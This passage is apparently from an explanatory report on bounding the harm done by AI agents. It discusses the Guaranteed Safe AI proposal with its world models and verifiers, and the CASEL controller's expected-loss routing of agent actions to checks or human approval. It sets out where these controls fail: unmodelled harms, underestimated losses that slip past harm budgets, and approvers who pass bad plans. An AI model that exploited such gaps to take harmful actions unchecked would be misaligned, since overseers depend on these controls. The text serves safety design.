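*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, makes the most ambitious proposal for bounds of this kind. Guaranteed safe AI has three parts: a model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the file-deletion example, these are the MDP, the harm costs and the model checker. ARIA, a British government research agency, took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme,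 which started with £59 million and Dalrymple as director.

The case for the proposal starts with the fact that testers can try only some situations. Bellot and colleagues show that even a perfectly rational agent can pass every test and still choose differently in other situations. A model covers situations that nobody has tried. Building one also means writing down its assumptions, so an outsider can point to one that is false. The verifier can check each plan before the agent acts, or check a small program that the language model wrote, as Gross did with networks for driving a simulated taxi. Neither check requires analyzing the language model itself. Bellot and colleagues think their results support the claim that safe AI needs explicit models of the world.

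The main objection is that nobody can build an adequate model of people or the world they live in. Researchers have no agreed definition even of mental workload, just one of the things that affect how a person reviews a plan. Even for Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues limited their shield to ten steps, partly because errors in a learned model add up over longer periods. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle environments with billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. Some harm also happens in ways no analyst anticipated. For example, an old file might turn out to be evidence in a lawsuit, but a model with no state for lawsuits would assign its deletion a harm of 0. A proof based on such a model could make people trust an agent more than they should.

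Supporters have three good replies. First, a safety model can leave people's decisions open instead of predicting them. The analyst then doesn't need a theory of workload, but still has to list everything a user can do. Second, the model only has to include the part of the world relevant to safety. That works well for Pac-Man, where the dots clearly don't matter, but less well for an office, where it is hard to know in advance which facts matter. Third, software can compare the model with events and stop the agent at the first contradiction, though the harm may already have happened by then.

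The strength of the objection depends mostly on the agent. The file-deleting agent has three tools and three buttons, and a developer can enforce most of its model. The developer would still have to estimate how often it drafts bad plans and what a lost file is worth. An assistant that can email anyone affects the world through what other people do next, which an allow-list can't restrict. If the model allowed for any reaction, the bound would be valid but probably so high that it would rule out every email.

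### Estimating the expected loss of each action

A weaker alternative is to estimate the harm of each action separately, without modeling the whole run. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a controller that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, the controller estimates p, the probability that the action is wrong, and c, how bad that would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected loss is p × c.

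The controller then chooses a response. It can run the action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify the request, ask a person to approve the action, or abstain. For each response m that suits the action, it computes

J(m) = γₘ p c + λ k(m) + μ q(m)

and picks the lowest. Here γₘ is the share of errors that get past the response, k is its computing cost and q is its cost in people's time. Suppose the file agent proposes a permanent deletion with p = 0.1 and c = 1. With the weights λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015, J is 0.1 for running it directly, about 0.062 for verification and 0.058 for approval, so the controller asks for approval.

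Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which actions to check, in a simulation with 120,000 test actions in each of 20 repetitions. A run counted as harmful if it included at least one serious error. All the methods below except the first used the same amount of computing:

| Method | Harmful runs | Actions sent for human approval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0% |
| Check the likeliest errors first | 14.75% | 6.9% |
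| Check the highest expected losses first | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a harm budget for each run | 11.82% | 4.3% |

Accounting for the size of the loss made the biggest difference. CASEL's formula did slightly worse on harm than ranking actions by expected loss, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals.

Zhang and colleagues state that CASEL is not a safety guarantee, but one part of it has a proof. If the developer has a random sample of actions like those in real use, a threshold rule limits the average loss per directly executed action, with a stated confidence. That limit held throughout the simulation. It does not cover the total loss over a run or the harm from actions that were checked first.

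The harm budget, much like the risk budget in a shield, was meant to limit the total harm in a run. It adds up the estimated losses of directly executed actions and stops running actions directly when the sum would pass a limit. This bounds the expected harm from those actions only if no estimate is below the true expected loss. In the simulation, the estimate was too low for 54% of directly executed actions, and actual harm exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10%. About half of all harm came from actions the budget didn't cover. The model-checking methods avoid underestimates by using the top of a confidence range.

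The simulation also relies on assumptions about how well each response works. Halving the effectiveness of every response raised the share of harmful runs from 7.02% to 21.0%. The assumption about approval is the most doubtful for an agent with an untrusted user, because it supposes that the person approving lets through only 4% of errors. If that person is the worst-case user of the file-deleting agent, they will approve every bad plan.
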